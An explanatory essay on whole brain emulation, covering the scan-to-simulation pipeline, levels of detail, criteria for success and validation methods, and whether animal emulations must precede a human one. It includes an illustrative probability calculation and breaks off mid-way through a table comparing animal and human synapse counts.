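# Validating a human brain emulation without emulating animals first

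## What a brain emulation is and what it means to validate one

Whole brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is a proposed way to copy the working of one particular brain into a computer. Researchers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it. The model should behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. Most of the vocabulary comes from a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation*. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and when a company claimed in March 2026 to have uploaded a fruit fly, people in the field objected sharply.

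A human brain emulation would be a model of a scanned brain running on a computer, and the difficulty is showing that the model is right before running it. Engineers usually find faults in a program by running it, but that is a poor way to treat something that might be a person. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect a working emulation to have sensations, a sense of identity and potentially a claim to human rights. The scanning methods that can now show synapses also destroy the brain, so nobody can go back for a measurement they missed. Published plans deal with this by emulating animals first, from worms and insects up to mice and larger mammals. The dispute is over whether that step could safely be skipped.

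### From tissue to a running model

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. Each one collects signals from others and, when it receives enough input, fires a brief electrical pulse called a spike. The spike travels down a thin fibre called the axon to synapses, which are contacts where one neuron makes the next more or less likely to fire, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses change with experience, and the usual view is that memories persist in the pattern of connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, a mouse about 70 million, an adult fruit fly about 140,000 and the worm *C. elegans* about 300, according to the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

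Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning, interpreting and simulating, which together are called the pipeline. To scan a brain, technicians fix it chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image the sections, so far nearly always with an electron microscope. To interpret the scan, software traces each neuron from section to section, finds the synapses, identifies cell types and estimates the values a model needs, such as the strength of each synapse. The resulting map of neurons and synapses is called a connectome. To simulate the brain, a program updates the state of every neuron and synapse from moment to moment, preferably with a simulated body and surroundings.

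Interpretation is the least developed part. Electron microscopy shows a cell's shape well but reveals little about which receptors and ion channels it has, which help determine how it responds. *Carboncopies Research*, a page from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes whole brain emulation, describes the conversion of brain data into working emulations as "almost non-existent".

### Emulation and simulation

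Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation, though people often use the two words interchangeably. In their usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. In their formal version, a system *S* has a state *x*(*t*) that changes by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), where *I* is the input, and its output is *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system *T*, with its own rule *F* and output function *G*, simulates *S* if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates *S* if, in addition, *F* is the same as *f* apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

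The extra condition is there because a flexible enough *G* can turn many kinds of internal activity into the right output. *The digital sphinx*, a preprint from the University of Washington, gives an example. The researchers took a network with fixed parameters derived from the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with no legs, and connected it to a simulated fly body through trainable networks. After they trained the connecting networks by reinforcement learning (trial and reward), the simulated fly walked.

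One reviewer for the journal eLife thought the result was more meaningful than it looks, since worm circuits do produce rhythms and walking is rhythmic. Another wanted to see the worm's network replaced with a randomly connected one, a control that the preprint discusses but does not run. Neither point makes the model an emulation of a fly. The reviewers' most useful question was whether the researchers could have told if the trained model meant anything, even if they had used a fly's brain and wired up the senses properly.

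*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) reports that Eon Systems, a start-up, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and looking for food beside a display of brain activity, and that its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the walking and grooming routines were already written into the body model, and that the brain model only switched them on.

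The brain model itself has better evidence behind it than the video does. It is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, in which each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires on reaching a threshold. Its connection strengths come from the fly connectome. With the other parameters fixed in advance, such a model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions, according to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). Nobody had trained a decoder to get the answer out, so the credit goes to the wiring. It is still a long way from showing that the whole fly brain works as the model does. (Philip Shiu, who led the work on the model, is a co-author of the State of Brain Emulation survey and holds equity in Eon.)

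The full-length version of that survey, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like.

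Zanichelli and colleagues also set a floor, the "minimal brain emulation", below which they class a model as a simulation. The model must:

- include approximately all of the brain's neurons
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses
- represent the diversity of cell types
- treat each neuron as at least a "point neuron", a spiking unit without spatial shape
- run at the timescale of spikes.

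This short list omits plasticity, the capacity of synapses to change, and neuromodulators such as dopamine. A model could therefore qualify under that wording without ever forming a new memory. The survey does describe its minimum as necessary but not sufficient, and it treats a model's faithfulness as a separate matter to be measured. The threshold for "whole brain" also differs between versions of the survey. The full-length report sets it at 90% of the neurons, while the web edition sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume, which a human model could meet with about four billion neurons missing.

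### Levels of detail

Every emulation leaves something out. Software that emulates an old computer reproduces the bits in its memory and ignores the currents in its circuits, which works because the logic does not depend on the fine behaviour of the currents. Sandberg and Bostrom call this independence scale separation. Whole brain emulation assumes that brains have it too, at some scale between atoms and the whole organ. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude in their roadmap that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack scale separation.

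The roadmap distinguishes eleven levels, from level 1, where a module stands for a whole mental function, down to level 11, quantum interactions within and between molecules. Three in the middle matter most:

- Level 4 is a spiking neural network, with the firing of each neuron and the changing state of each synapse.
- Level 5 adds the electrical detail of the cell membrane: ion channels, currents and voltages, usually computed for many small compartments of each neuron.
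- Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the chemicals of metabolism.

Participants in an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford generally favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that a first emulation might need elements of levels 8 and 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes. Finer levels need far more computing power. By the roadmap's estimates, running a human brain emulation takes 10<sup>18</sup> floating-point operations a second at level 4 and 10<sup>25</sup> at level 6, ten million times as many.

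A poll of workshop guests is weak evidence, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details a faithful emulation needs among the field's central unresolved problems.

### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom grade success separately from detail. Their scale has nine entries.

| Criterion | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all objects at a given size, with their properties and interactions |
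| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, with each object in the brain matched to one in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
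| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Survival of the original person in the emulation |

The parts list, the scan and the database are only steps toward an emulation. Criterion 3, species-typical activity, is the first that a running model can pass or fail. It is a fairly coarse test, since people with severe brain damage also sleep and wake, and a model that does both could still have a great deal wrong with it.

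Criterion 4, species-typical behaviour, requires much more, because the model has to act appropriately over long periods and learn as a human does. But it does not have to behave like the particular person who was scanned. A model that had lost all of that person's memories might still meet the criterion if it could learn new things.

Criterion 5 requires the emulation's activity to resemble that of the original individual's brain more closely than any other brain's does, and requires the emulation to keep most of that brain's memories and skills. If the original is an animal, someone who knew it should be able to recognise it in the emulation. The comparison with other brains is a weak test by itself, because a badly damaged copy of a person might still resemble that person more than anybody else does. How strict the criterion is depends mostly on the memories, skills and correct responses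 it requires, and "most" allows some loss. General knowledge of the species is enough to test criteria 3 and 4, but testing criterion 5 also requires facts about the individual, collected before the scan.

The roadmap concentrates on criteria 1 to 5 and sets aside 6a to 6c because of the conceptual difficulties around consciousness. That was a reasonable way to keep an engineering document manageable, but it means that whether an emulation suffers, which belongs under 6b, falls outside the criteria it examines.

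### Verification and validation

*Rigorous Neural Network Simulations* (Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the system of interest (here a piece of brain), the mathematical model (equations that supposedly describe it) and the executable model (the code). Verification checks the code against the equations, and validation checks the results of running the code against the brain. The paper puts verification first. If the output of unverified code disagrees with the tissue, nobody can tell whether the theory is wrong or the code has a bug.

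Trensch and colleagues rebuilt a published network of 1,000 model neurons on SpiNNaker, a computer designed for neural networks that works with limited numerical precision. Small deviations in single neurons changed the activity of the whole network, even though it was less than a hundredth the size of a fly's brain. After repeated corrections the two versions agreed well, but this did not show that either was an accurate model of the cortex. When no experimental data can settle that question, Trensch and colleagues call agreement between two models "substantiation", a weaker term than "validation".

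For a full emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom name five things that need checking:

- **Scanning:** do the images show what was in the tissue?
- **Scan interpretation:** has the software found the right neurons, synapses, cell types and strengths?
- **Neuroscience models:** do the equations for neurons, synapses and learning match living ones? One approach is to run the same circuit at several levels of detail and see where the results begin to differ.
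- **Implementation:** does the program compute those equations correctly? This is verification in the strict sense. Linssen and Koene give the example of a simulation that advances in too large a time step, so that its neurons fire in step with one another when they should not.
- **Final success:** does the finished emulation meet the criteria set for it?

Good results on the first four would not guarantee the fifth, since errors too small to notice at each stage could combine. The roadmap's one-page chapter on this compares neuroscience to the early "debugging" days of software development, because neuroscientists usually test their data and procedures only by replication, or ad hoc when something unexpected happens.

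Validation measures how closely an emulation matches the original brain, not how well it performs. Linssen and Koene note that if the person scanned had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. The same reasoning favours perturbation tests, in which experimenters stimulate or silence chosen neurons, or disturb the whole animal, and compare the response with the model's. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* says a model worm should react to a poke or a flash of light as the real worm would, and should keep behaving like a worm without accumulating errors.

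That last demand may be too strict. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny differences between two copies grow until the copies behave differently, and Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that brains contain chaotic dynamics. If they do, even a good emulation would diverge from its original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the brain might have done. In practice, this pushes validators towards comparing statistics such as average firing rates, the intervals between spikes, and the correlations between neurons.

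Nobody has settled how closely an emulation must match a brain to count as valid. Years ago, Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* criticised Henry Markram's Blue Brain, a supercomputer project to simulate brain tissue, for lacking a well-defined criterion of success. In *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues (2018) called validation against reference data indispensable but reported no accepted consensus in the field. The 2025 survey again found no standardised criteria.

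Reference data are scarce as well. No one has simultaneously recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at single-cell resolution. The closest recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and half of the nervous system in *C. elegans*, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes. The largest volume of human brain tissue mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

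### A synapse missing from the scan

Suppose a branch of an axon, 50 nanometres across, fades from view between two tissue sections, and the tracing software ends it just short of its synapse. The database then has no entry for that synapse, so the model lacks the connection even if its synapse equations are excellent and the code computes them exactly. Verification cannot reveal the error, because it only checks that the code matches the model. Checking the emulation's sleep rhythms and ordinary speech probably wouldn't reveal it either.

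Linssen and Koene treat omissions of this kind as a practical concern because proofreading of a fruit fly larva's connectome suggests that the reconstruction missed some synapses. Losing one synapse would rarely matter, but missing one in a thousand of the 10<sup>15</sup> connections that the roadmap assumes for a human model would leave out 10<sup>12</sup>. The harm depends on where the gaps fall and how robustly the network stores information. Linssen and Koene worry that the gaps could erase or distort memories, which would look like amnesia for events before the scan. A systematic error might be worse. If the software tended to miss synapses that restrain firing, the entire network could become too excitable, which would look more like illness than memory loss.

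The best chance to catch such an error is during interpretation, by testing on tissue whose wiring is already known. If the error is missed then, the first sign of it might be that an emulated person who is already running cannot remember something.

### Four positions

People disagree about where that earlier testing should happen. Sandberg and Bostrom would build animal emulations first. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) likewise proposes that researchers settle which details matter in animals with fewer than a million neurons before moving on to mammals. The direct route goes from scanned human tissue to a running human emulation with no complete animal emulation in between. Another approach would replace the animals with living slices of human brain left over from surgery and computer-generated tissue of the kind the Carboncopies Foundation proposes. The makers of the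 computer-generated tissue know every connection in it. The most cautious position is that no available test could justify running a human emulation, and that for now nobody should try.

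## The case for emulating animals first

People who want to emulate animals first argue that as many of the mistakes as possible should happen in animals. If an emulated fly does nothing but twitch, a laboratory can scan another fly and try again, a hundred times if necessary, comparing each emulation with how that fly behaved when it was alive. Nobody can scan the same person twice, and there would usually be no recordings of the person's neurons to compare with the emulation. A faulty human emulation might also suffer before anyone found the fault.

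Since 2008, published plans have mostly put animal emulations before human ones. In *Where We Go From Here*, Koene (2019) asked researchers to work out what would count as a successful emulation of one specific fruit fly, and how they would validate it, before turning to human minds. He wanted to keep the physics separate from the philosophy for as long as possible. In May 2026, the Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, published an article that follows the same order. It puts full emulations of the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly three to eight years away and a human one probably a few decades away.

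### The 2008 milestones

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into two phases. In the first phase, researchers develop the separate techniques and settle basic questions, such as which level of detail is enough. The second begins once a largely automated pipeline can turn a tissue sample into a running model. They expect the main problem from then on to be applying proven methods to bigger brains. Their milestones run from small test cases to a human, and each adds a test that the previous one can't provide.

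The first milestone is a set of ground truth models, pieces of biology for which researchers already know the right answer. Researchers scan such a piece, interpret the scan, simulate the result and compare each output with the known answer. This measures the error in each step, but it doesn't show that a piece of brain rebuilt from the results would work.

Partial emulation does test that. Researchers build a complete model of one neural system, such as a retina, from a scan of one individual rather than from species averages. Sandberg and Bostrom think the retina is a promising place to start because it is easy to reach, well studied and not too complex, and its input is simply light. For many other parts of the brain, nobody knows the inputs or the correct outputs well enough. But a retina doesn't move a body, and some errors might appear only when a whole nervous system does so and then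 has to respond to what the movement changed.

The worm *C. elegans* is a natural first candidate for emulation. Every adult has the same fixed set of cells, and its few hundred neurons make up the smallest complete nervous system on the list. Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless allow that the field might skip it and start with a more complex invertebrate.

There are good reasons to consider skipping the worm. Worms have such similar wiring that a generic model might fit a particular worm almost as well as a model built from that worm's own scan, so success would be weak evidence that the method captures an individual. It would still be some evidence, because Zanichelli and colleagues note that some synapses differ even between genetically identical worms. They also report that only a few of the worm's neurons are thought to fire spikes, so a method that worked on worms could still fail on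 the spiking neurons that make up most of a fly's brain or a human's. One advantage of the worm is that it is among the easiest animals in which to switch single neurons on and off.

At the next milestone, an invertebrate that learns, the tests become hard to pass by luck. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a snail or an insect. If researchers train the animal before scanning it, they can check whether the emulation still has the trained response. Suppose a bee has learned that a particular smell means sugar. Other bees don't know this, and no database about the species contains it. If the emulated bee responds to the smell and a model of an untrained bee does not, the memory must have come from the scan.

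Bees would allow stricter versions of this test. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, points out that honeybees keep memories for months and tell each other where food is by dancing. If an emulated bee's dance gave the location of a feeder the living bee had visited, that would be strong evidence that the emulation had preserved the living bee's memory.

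A mouse or rat would test whether the method can handle the anatomy of a mammal. Mammalian neurons are harder to trace partly because of their size. If each section is 20 nanometres thick, the tracing software has to follow a one-millimetre axon through 50,000 images. An error rate that does little harm in a fly could break the tracings of most long axons in a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people who correct these tracings by hand find mammalian neurons much harder than fly neurons, because mammalian neurons are bigger and have more complicated shapes.

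Sandberg and Bostrom want to use large mammals to learn more about how well individuality, memory and skills survive, and to investigate safety. Individuality is easier to judge in a large mammal than in a mouse. Someone who has lived with a dog for ten years knows how it greets people and what frightens it, and would probably notice if the emulation had the wrong temperament. Sandberg and Bostrom don't explain what they mean by safety. Presumably a large mammal could show seizures, panic or signs of pain in forms that people recognise, and the team could learn to detect and stop them before a human was at risk, though an animal might suffer them instead.

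Only the last milestone, an interactive human emulation, can test speech, a person's own account of how they feel, or anything else that other species lack. The case for emulating animals first is that by then, the remaining unknowns should be the specifically human ones.

In 2008, computing costs seemed likely to force researchers to emulate animals before humans. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates that a mouse brain has 0.1% of the synapses of a human brain, a cat 3% and a macaque 14%. Assuming that the computing load grows with the number of synapses, they calculated that a mouse emulation would become affordable 11 to 19 years before a human one at the same level of detail. Researchers could have worked on animals while they waited. The cost argument is weaker now, so emulating animals first will have to be a deliberate choice. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the largest AI clusters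 already have enough raw processing power for a human-scale model with fairly simple neurons, although memory and the links between chips remain bottlenecks.

### Comparing a model with the animal it came from

The best reason to decide that way is an experiment that researchers can do on an animal and can't do on a person. Sandberg and Bostrom supply the training and the memory test, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe the recording, perturbation, scanning and comparison. Put together, the protocol looks like this:

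1. Train the animal to do something it doesn't do by instinct, such as approaching an odour that predicts food.
2. Record as many of its neurons as possible while it rests, moves and performs the task. Set some of the recordings aside.
3. Stimulate and silence chosen neurons, and record how the other neurons and the animal respond. Set some of these results aside too.
4. Kill the animal, fix its brain chemically and scan it.
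5. Match the recorded neurons to the same neurons in the scan, and build the model without looking at the data set aside.
6. Give the model the same inputs and the same perturbations, compare its responses with the hidden data, and check whether it has kept the trained response.

For the second step, researchers mostly use calcium imaging. They give the neurons a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron fires, and film the glow through a microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one set of recordings from about 60 freely moving worms, with around 150 neurons in each worm's head filmed for 16 minutes at 1.7 images a second.

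Zanichelli and colleagues want to use the recordings both to fit the model's unknown values and to check the finished model. Setting some data aside for the check matters because a model with thousands of adjustable values can reproduce almost anything its builders tune it to reproduce, so a good match to the data used for fitting would prove very little. Recordings withheld from fitting are a fairer test. Withheld recordings of the brain's response to perturbations are fairer still, because the model then has to predict what the brain does in a state it would never have entered by itself.

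The perturbations also reveal causes that longer recordings can't. Suppose two neurons always fire together. The first may be driving the second, or a third may be driving both. If researchers silence the first and the second keeps firing, the first wasn't driving it. Across a whole brain, very different sets of connection strengths can produce identical natural activity, and researchers can tell them apart only by perturbing the brain.

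Researchers usually interfere with neurons using optogenetics, giving them a protein that lets light switch them on or off. The light that stimulates one neuron can spoil the image of another. But large-scale experiments are now realistic, since one group has measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head.

The final comparison can take several forms. In the ZAPBench benchmark, a model receives ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish's brain and must predict the next thirty. The score is the average size of the error. A purely statistical program could score well without containing anything like a fish's wiring. A rival proposal, the "embodied Turing test", checks only whether a virtual animal behaves like a real one in new surroundings, so it ignores mismatches inside the model. Zanichelli and colleagues would combine both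 kinds of test with perturbations. That seems right, because a model that passes one test for the wrong reasons is likely to fail another.

Almost none of this is possible with a person. Doctors record from single neurons in patients, but only in clinical settings and from tiny areas. Researchers will not breed people with glowing neurons, or choose the day of someone's death so that the scan matches the last recording. A volunteer could leave behind diaries, test results and hospital brain scans, which would help to check memories and personality but would be of little use in checking whether the right neurons were firing. Each volunteer would also be unique, whereas a laboratory could run the protocol on fifty flies and, if the models of twelve failed, look for what those twelve had in common.

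Nobody has yet completed the protocol on a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that combine structure and function from the same individual exceptionally rare. The full protocol may also remain limited to small animals. The best recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and light does not penetrate tissue deeply enough to reach most of the rest. In a dog or a monkey, the comparison would depend on a sample of neurons and on behaviour. The test is therefore strongest in the animals least like us, and the case for the large-mammal stage has to rest more on observed behaviour.

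### The "detail-first" strategy

In the 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues turn this into a plan they call a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same individuals in three small animals: the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues give two reasons for this strategy.

One reason to emulate animals first is to find out which biological details matter, such as gap junctions (direct electrical contacts between neurons), particular proteins, the non-neuronal cells called glia, and neuromodulators. Researchers could build a model of a fly with everything they can measure, then remove one detail at a time and see when the model stops matching the fly. Running the same circuit at several levels of detail, as Sandberg and Bostrom suggest, can't replace this, because it shows only which details affect the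 most detailed model's behavior. Researchers would still have to check that model against a real brain for which they have good records.

Even tiny animals are complicated enough to make emulating them informative. The genes of the worm C. elegans encode more than 300 neuropeptides, roughly one for every neuron. These small signalling molecules can act outside synapses, so they don't appear in a wiring diagram. A worm model without them would test whether a wiring diagram is enough for an emulation before researchers have spent much money.

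Researchers who emulate animals first will also learn what a scan must record before they destroy anything irreplaceable. Expansion microscopy swells tissue so that ordinary light can resolve small structures, and it can keep labels that identify particular proteins. An electron microscope misses most of these proteins. If a team scanned a person's brain with an electron microscope and discovered ten years later that it needed the proteins, it could not rescan the brain, because the sections would be gone or chemically unsuitable. A team working on flies could scan more flies. For anyone who cares about the person being scanned, I think this is a stronger argument than any about money.

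The other reason is to justify the cost of emulating mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that proofreading the wiring of one mouse brain could cost more than $1 billion, and they argue that funders will want to see working emulations of small animals before paying that much. But prices are falling quickly. One recent AI system reportedly made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. If that holds up, funders will have less spending to justify, and the case for emulating small animals first will depend mostly on the first reason.

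Zanichelli and colleagues want technology for mammals to advance alongside the work on the fly, including cheaper scanning and better ways to infer what a neuron does from its structure and molecules. Researchers would learn the rules for that inference from small animals, the only ones in which they can measure both what a neuron does and its structure and molecules. They would then apply the rules to larger brains that they can scan but can't fully record.

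Collins argues for insects in particular. In 2018 he thought that an emulated insect was feasible within 20 years, and estimated that a detailed fruit fly model would need about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The fastest supercomputers at the time could do a hundred times that. He expected the first attempt at any model to be wrong, and considered repeated comparison with living insects essential.

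Collins wrote that integrate-and-fire neurons were almost certainly too simple for a realistic insect, but the fly model whose predictions about feeding and grooming mostly held up uses them. He may still be right about the whole fly, since feeding and grooming are a small part of what a fly does. Experiments on flies can settle this kind of disagreement, and nobody should want to settle it by experimenting on a person.

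Collins also thinks an accurately emulated insect might be conscious, which would give people an early chance to write ethical rules for emulated minds. He worries that it would be too easy to dismiss a human emulation as non-human and run painful experiments on it. Practising these rules on insects would help only if people took the possibility of insect suffering seriously. A programme that made thousands of faulty fly emulations could also do considerable harm.

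Emulating animals first would also delay human emulation. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. Eighteen years later, the Allen Institute still estimates that a fly emulation is three to eight years away, with the mouse and any larger mammal to follow.

### An illustrative calculation

How much would that delay improve safety? Suppose a human emulation depends on twenty assumptions, matching the number of capabilities that Sandberg and Bostrom list as necessary, from fixing the tissue to simulating the surroundings. Suppose also that each is 95% likely to be right and that they are independent, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The chance that all twenty are right is then 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%.

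Suppose that fifteen of the twenty assumptions also apply to animals and five are specific to humans. If the animal stages cut the chance of error on each of the fifteen from 5% to 1% and leave it at 5% for the other five, the chance that all twenty hold is 0.99<sup>15</sup> × 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%.

These inputs are invented, so neither result is a forecast. The model also treats every wrong assumption as fatal, whereas a real emulation would probably survive some errors and be damaged by others. And it assumes that people who skip animals do no other testing, which is unfair to them, because work on human slices or computer-generated tissue might reduce some of the same errors. The calculation is more useful for seeing which inputs matter:

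| Assumptions | Animals skipped | Animals first |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen shared with animals, all independent | 36% | 67% |
| Only five shared with animals, all independent | 36% | 44% |
| Fifteen shared, with errors in groups of five | 81% | 92% |
| Fifteen shared, with a 10% chance that the animal tests miss everything | 36% | 63% |

The benefit of emulating animals first depends heavily on how many assumptions animal and human emulations share. If they share only five, years of work on animals raise the figure by eight percentage points. If they share fifteen, even perfect animal stages could not raise it above 77%, because the five human-specific assumptions would remain untested.

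Treating the assumptions as independent is the least realistic part. If synapse size turned out to be a poor guide to synapse strength, for example, the estimates for many cell types would be wrong together. The third row treats the twenty assumptions as four groups of five, each of which is entirely right or entirely wrong. Three groups are shared with animals and one is specific to humans. The chance of success without animals rises to 81%, because there are now four things to get right instead of twenty. Emulating animals first adds only 11 points, but it still cuts the chance of failure by more than half.

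Correlation can also make the animal stages more useful. If the human-specific assumptions tend to be right when the shared ones are, success in animals is evidence for both, so the real benefit is larger than the third row shows.

The last row covers a different kind of correlation, in the tests. Every laboratory might rely on behaviours that a bad model can imitate, in which case fifteen apparent successes would be the same mistake repeated fifteen times. A 10% chance of this lowers 67% to 63%, and a 50% chance would lower it to 51%, so the estimate depends heavily on the quality of the tests.

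### Are the stages there for proof or for funding?

A sceptic could conclude from the same plans that animal emulations are included mainly to raise money. Sandberg and Bostrom say that the choice of species should take account of existing research communities, the likelihood of funding and academic impact. Collins hopes that a virtual insect would stop people from regarding brain emulation as too ambitious to fund. One of the two stated reasons for the "detail-first" strategy is about investment. None of this shows that a human emulation would be unsafe if no animals were emulated first.

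The sceptic is right about the motives. Researchers use fruit flies rather than some obscure beetle because flies are convenient, but that has no bearing on whether a model of a trained fly remembers its training. Convenience even improves the test, because a popular laboratory animal comes with genetic tools, earlier data to check against and enough specimens to repeat the experiment.

The objection is stronger for stages that have no clear way to fail. Sandberg and Bostrom quote the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who argued that people proposing an untested technology should list its uncertainties and design experiments to reduce them, and that nobody should base an important decision on a proposal without such a list. The trained invertebrate meets that standard because the test has a clear result: the emulation has the memory or it doesn't. Recognising a familiar large mammal could also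 meet it, if the judges did not know which emulation they were looking at. The small-mammal stage, as written, only has to show that the method can cope with a mammal's anatomy, and a funder might accept a video of a virtual mouse running around as proof. This stage would need a trained mouse, hidden recordings and a pass mark that the team had published before the scan to count as evidence for a human emulation.

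## The case for going straight to a human brain

Almost nobody argues in print for skipping animals. Even Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay whose author thinks today's readers may live to see a human brain running on a computer, starts with fruit flies and fish larvae before moving on to mice and humans. The case for going straight to humans therefore has to draw on arguments people make for other purposes. Two research programmes, one at Fudan University in Shanghai and one for people with epilepsy, model human brains without first emulating an animal, though neither has produced an emulation.

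### Reasons to skip the animals

The best technical reason to skip animals comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, although they don't use it to argue for that. They assume that emulating a brain doesn't require understanding it as a whole, only a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes. If rhythms across the cortex turn out to matter for thought, a model with the right neurons and synapses will produce them, even if nobody knows what they are for.

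If that is right, a working mouse emulation is less useful than it seems. A human emulation needs the rules for human neurons and synapses, which researchers can study in small pieces of human tissue. Emulating a whole brain would then be mostly a matter of scale. But Sandberg and Bostrom also think that builders need some functional understanding, both to decide which data to collect and to test the result. And rules that look complete in a small piece of tissue can lack something that matters only in a whole animal, such as a hormone that changes activity across the brain when the animal is hungry. Emulating a fly would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether this happens.

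A related reason is that human neurons and synapses differ from those of other species, so some of the biology has to come from humans anyway. Someone with a fixed budget might prefer to spend it on the five human-specific assumptions in the invented calculation, which animal stages leave untested. But if work on human tissue settled all five and nobody tested the other fifteen, the chance of success would be only 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or about 46%. Human tissue could help with the fifteen as well. Studying it doesn't require emulating a human brain, though, so this is a reason to do more work on human tissue whether or not animals are emulated first.

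Unlike a mouse, a human volunteer can consent. But consent is worth most when the volunteer knows roughly what might go wrong. Doctors can tell people who join a drug trial what the drug did to animals and to earlier patients. The first volunteer on the direct route would have no such record, so skipping the animals makes it harder to give informed consent. It is also unclear whom the consent covers. If the emulation is conscious and is not the same person as the volunteer, it has to live with the result of someone else's decision. The emulation might also want to stop, even if it remembers consenting.

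People can also say what is wrong with them. An emulated mouse that sits in a corner might be ill, frightened or badly connected to its virtual legs, and it can't say which. An emulated human could say that the left half of the room is missing, or that they recognise their sister but feel nothing. It is hard to think of an animal test that would find errors like these.

Such reports would be hard to interpret. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that new emulations may need time to learn to use their unfamiliar bodies, and that a person would probably find a merely adequate virtual environment confining or short of sensations. A complaint of numbness could therefore come from a fault in the neurons, the simulated skin or the virtual environment. Some brain damage also stops people from noticing it, as when patients insist after certain strokes that a paralysed arm works. An emulation with a fault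 in its language areas might not be able to report anything. Even a clear report would come too late to prevent the first harm, because the emulated person must already exist to make it.

Animal stages could also create emulated animals that suffer. A laboratory that needs a hundred attempts to emulate a mouse correctly will have made ninety-nine faulty emulations. The risk of suffering is a reason to keep the animal stages few and small, and to find as many errors as possible in models too simple to feel anything. It is a weaker reason to start with a human, because the faults that would have hurt an animal might then hurt a person.

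Concern for animals could also lead a country to ban animal emulations because animals can't consent, while allowing human ones because volunteers can. Human tissue would then be the only legal material for a complete emulation. Even if the ban protected vertebrates but not insects, laboratories could emulate a fly, but the first mammal they emulated would have to be a human.

This seems possible but not very likely. Legislators who worried about suffering in an emulated mouse would probably worry at least as much about an emulated human, and would restrict both. Even a ban on animal emulations alone wouldn't make a human emulation any safer. If the law covered only complete emulations, laboratories could still scan dead animals, record from living ones and emulate small pieces of their nervous systems.

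### Which technology arrives last

People may also skip animals because human emulation could become possible at about the same time as animal emulation. An emulation needs a scanner, a computer, and models good enough to turn the scan into working neurons and synapses, and all three must be ready for a brain of the size in question. If the last requirement to be met is easier to meet for small brains, researchers will be able to emulate a mouse years before a human, but if it is equally hard for small and large brains, there may be no such gap.

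Computing power is the clearest example of a technology that small brains need less of. The gap Sandberg and Bostrom calculated between mouse and human emulations depends on how fast computing power per dollar grows. They expected it to grow tenfold every 6.4 years for commodity computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. If an animal has a fraction *s* of the synapses in a human brain, and a tenfold improvement takes *D* years, then emulating the animal becomes affordable *D* × log<sub>10</sub>(1/*s*) years before emulating a human. A mouse has a thousandth of the synapses, so the gap is 3 × 6.4, or about 19 years, for commodity computers and 3 × 3.7, or about 11 years, for supercomputers.

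| Animal | Share of human synapses | Years before a human (commodity computers) | Years before a human (supercomputers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque | 14% | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Cat | 3% | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Rat | 0.26% | 16 | 9.6 |
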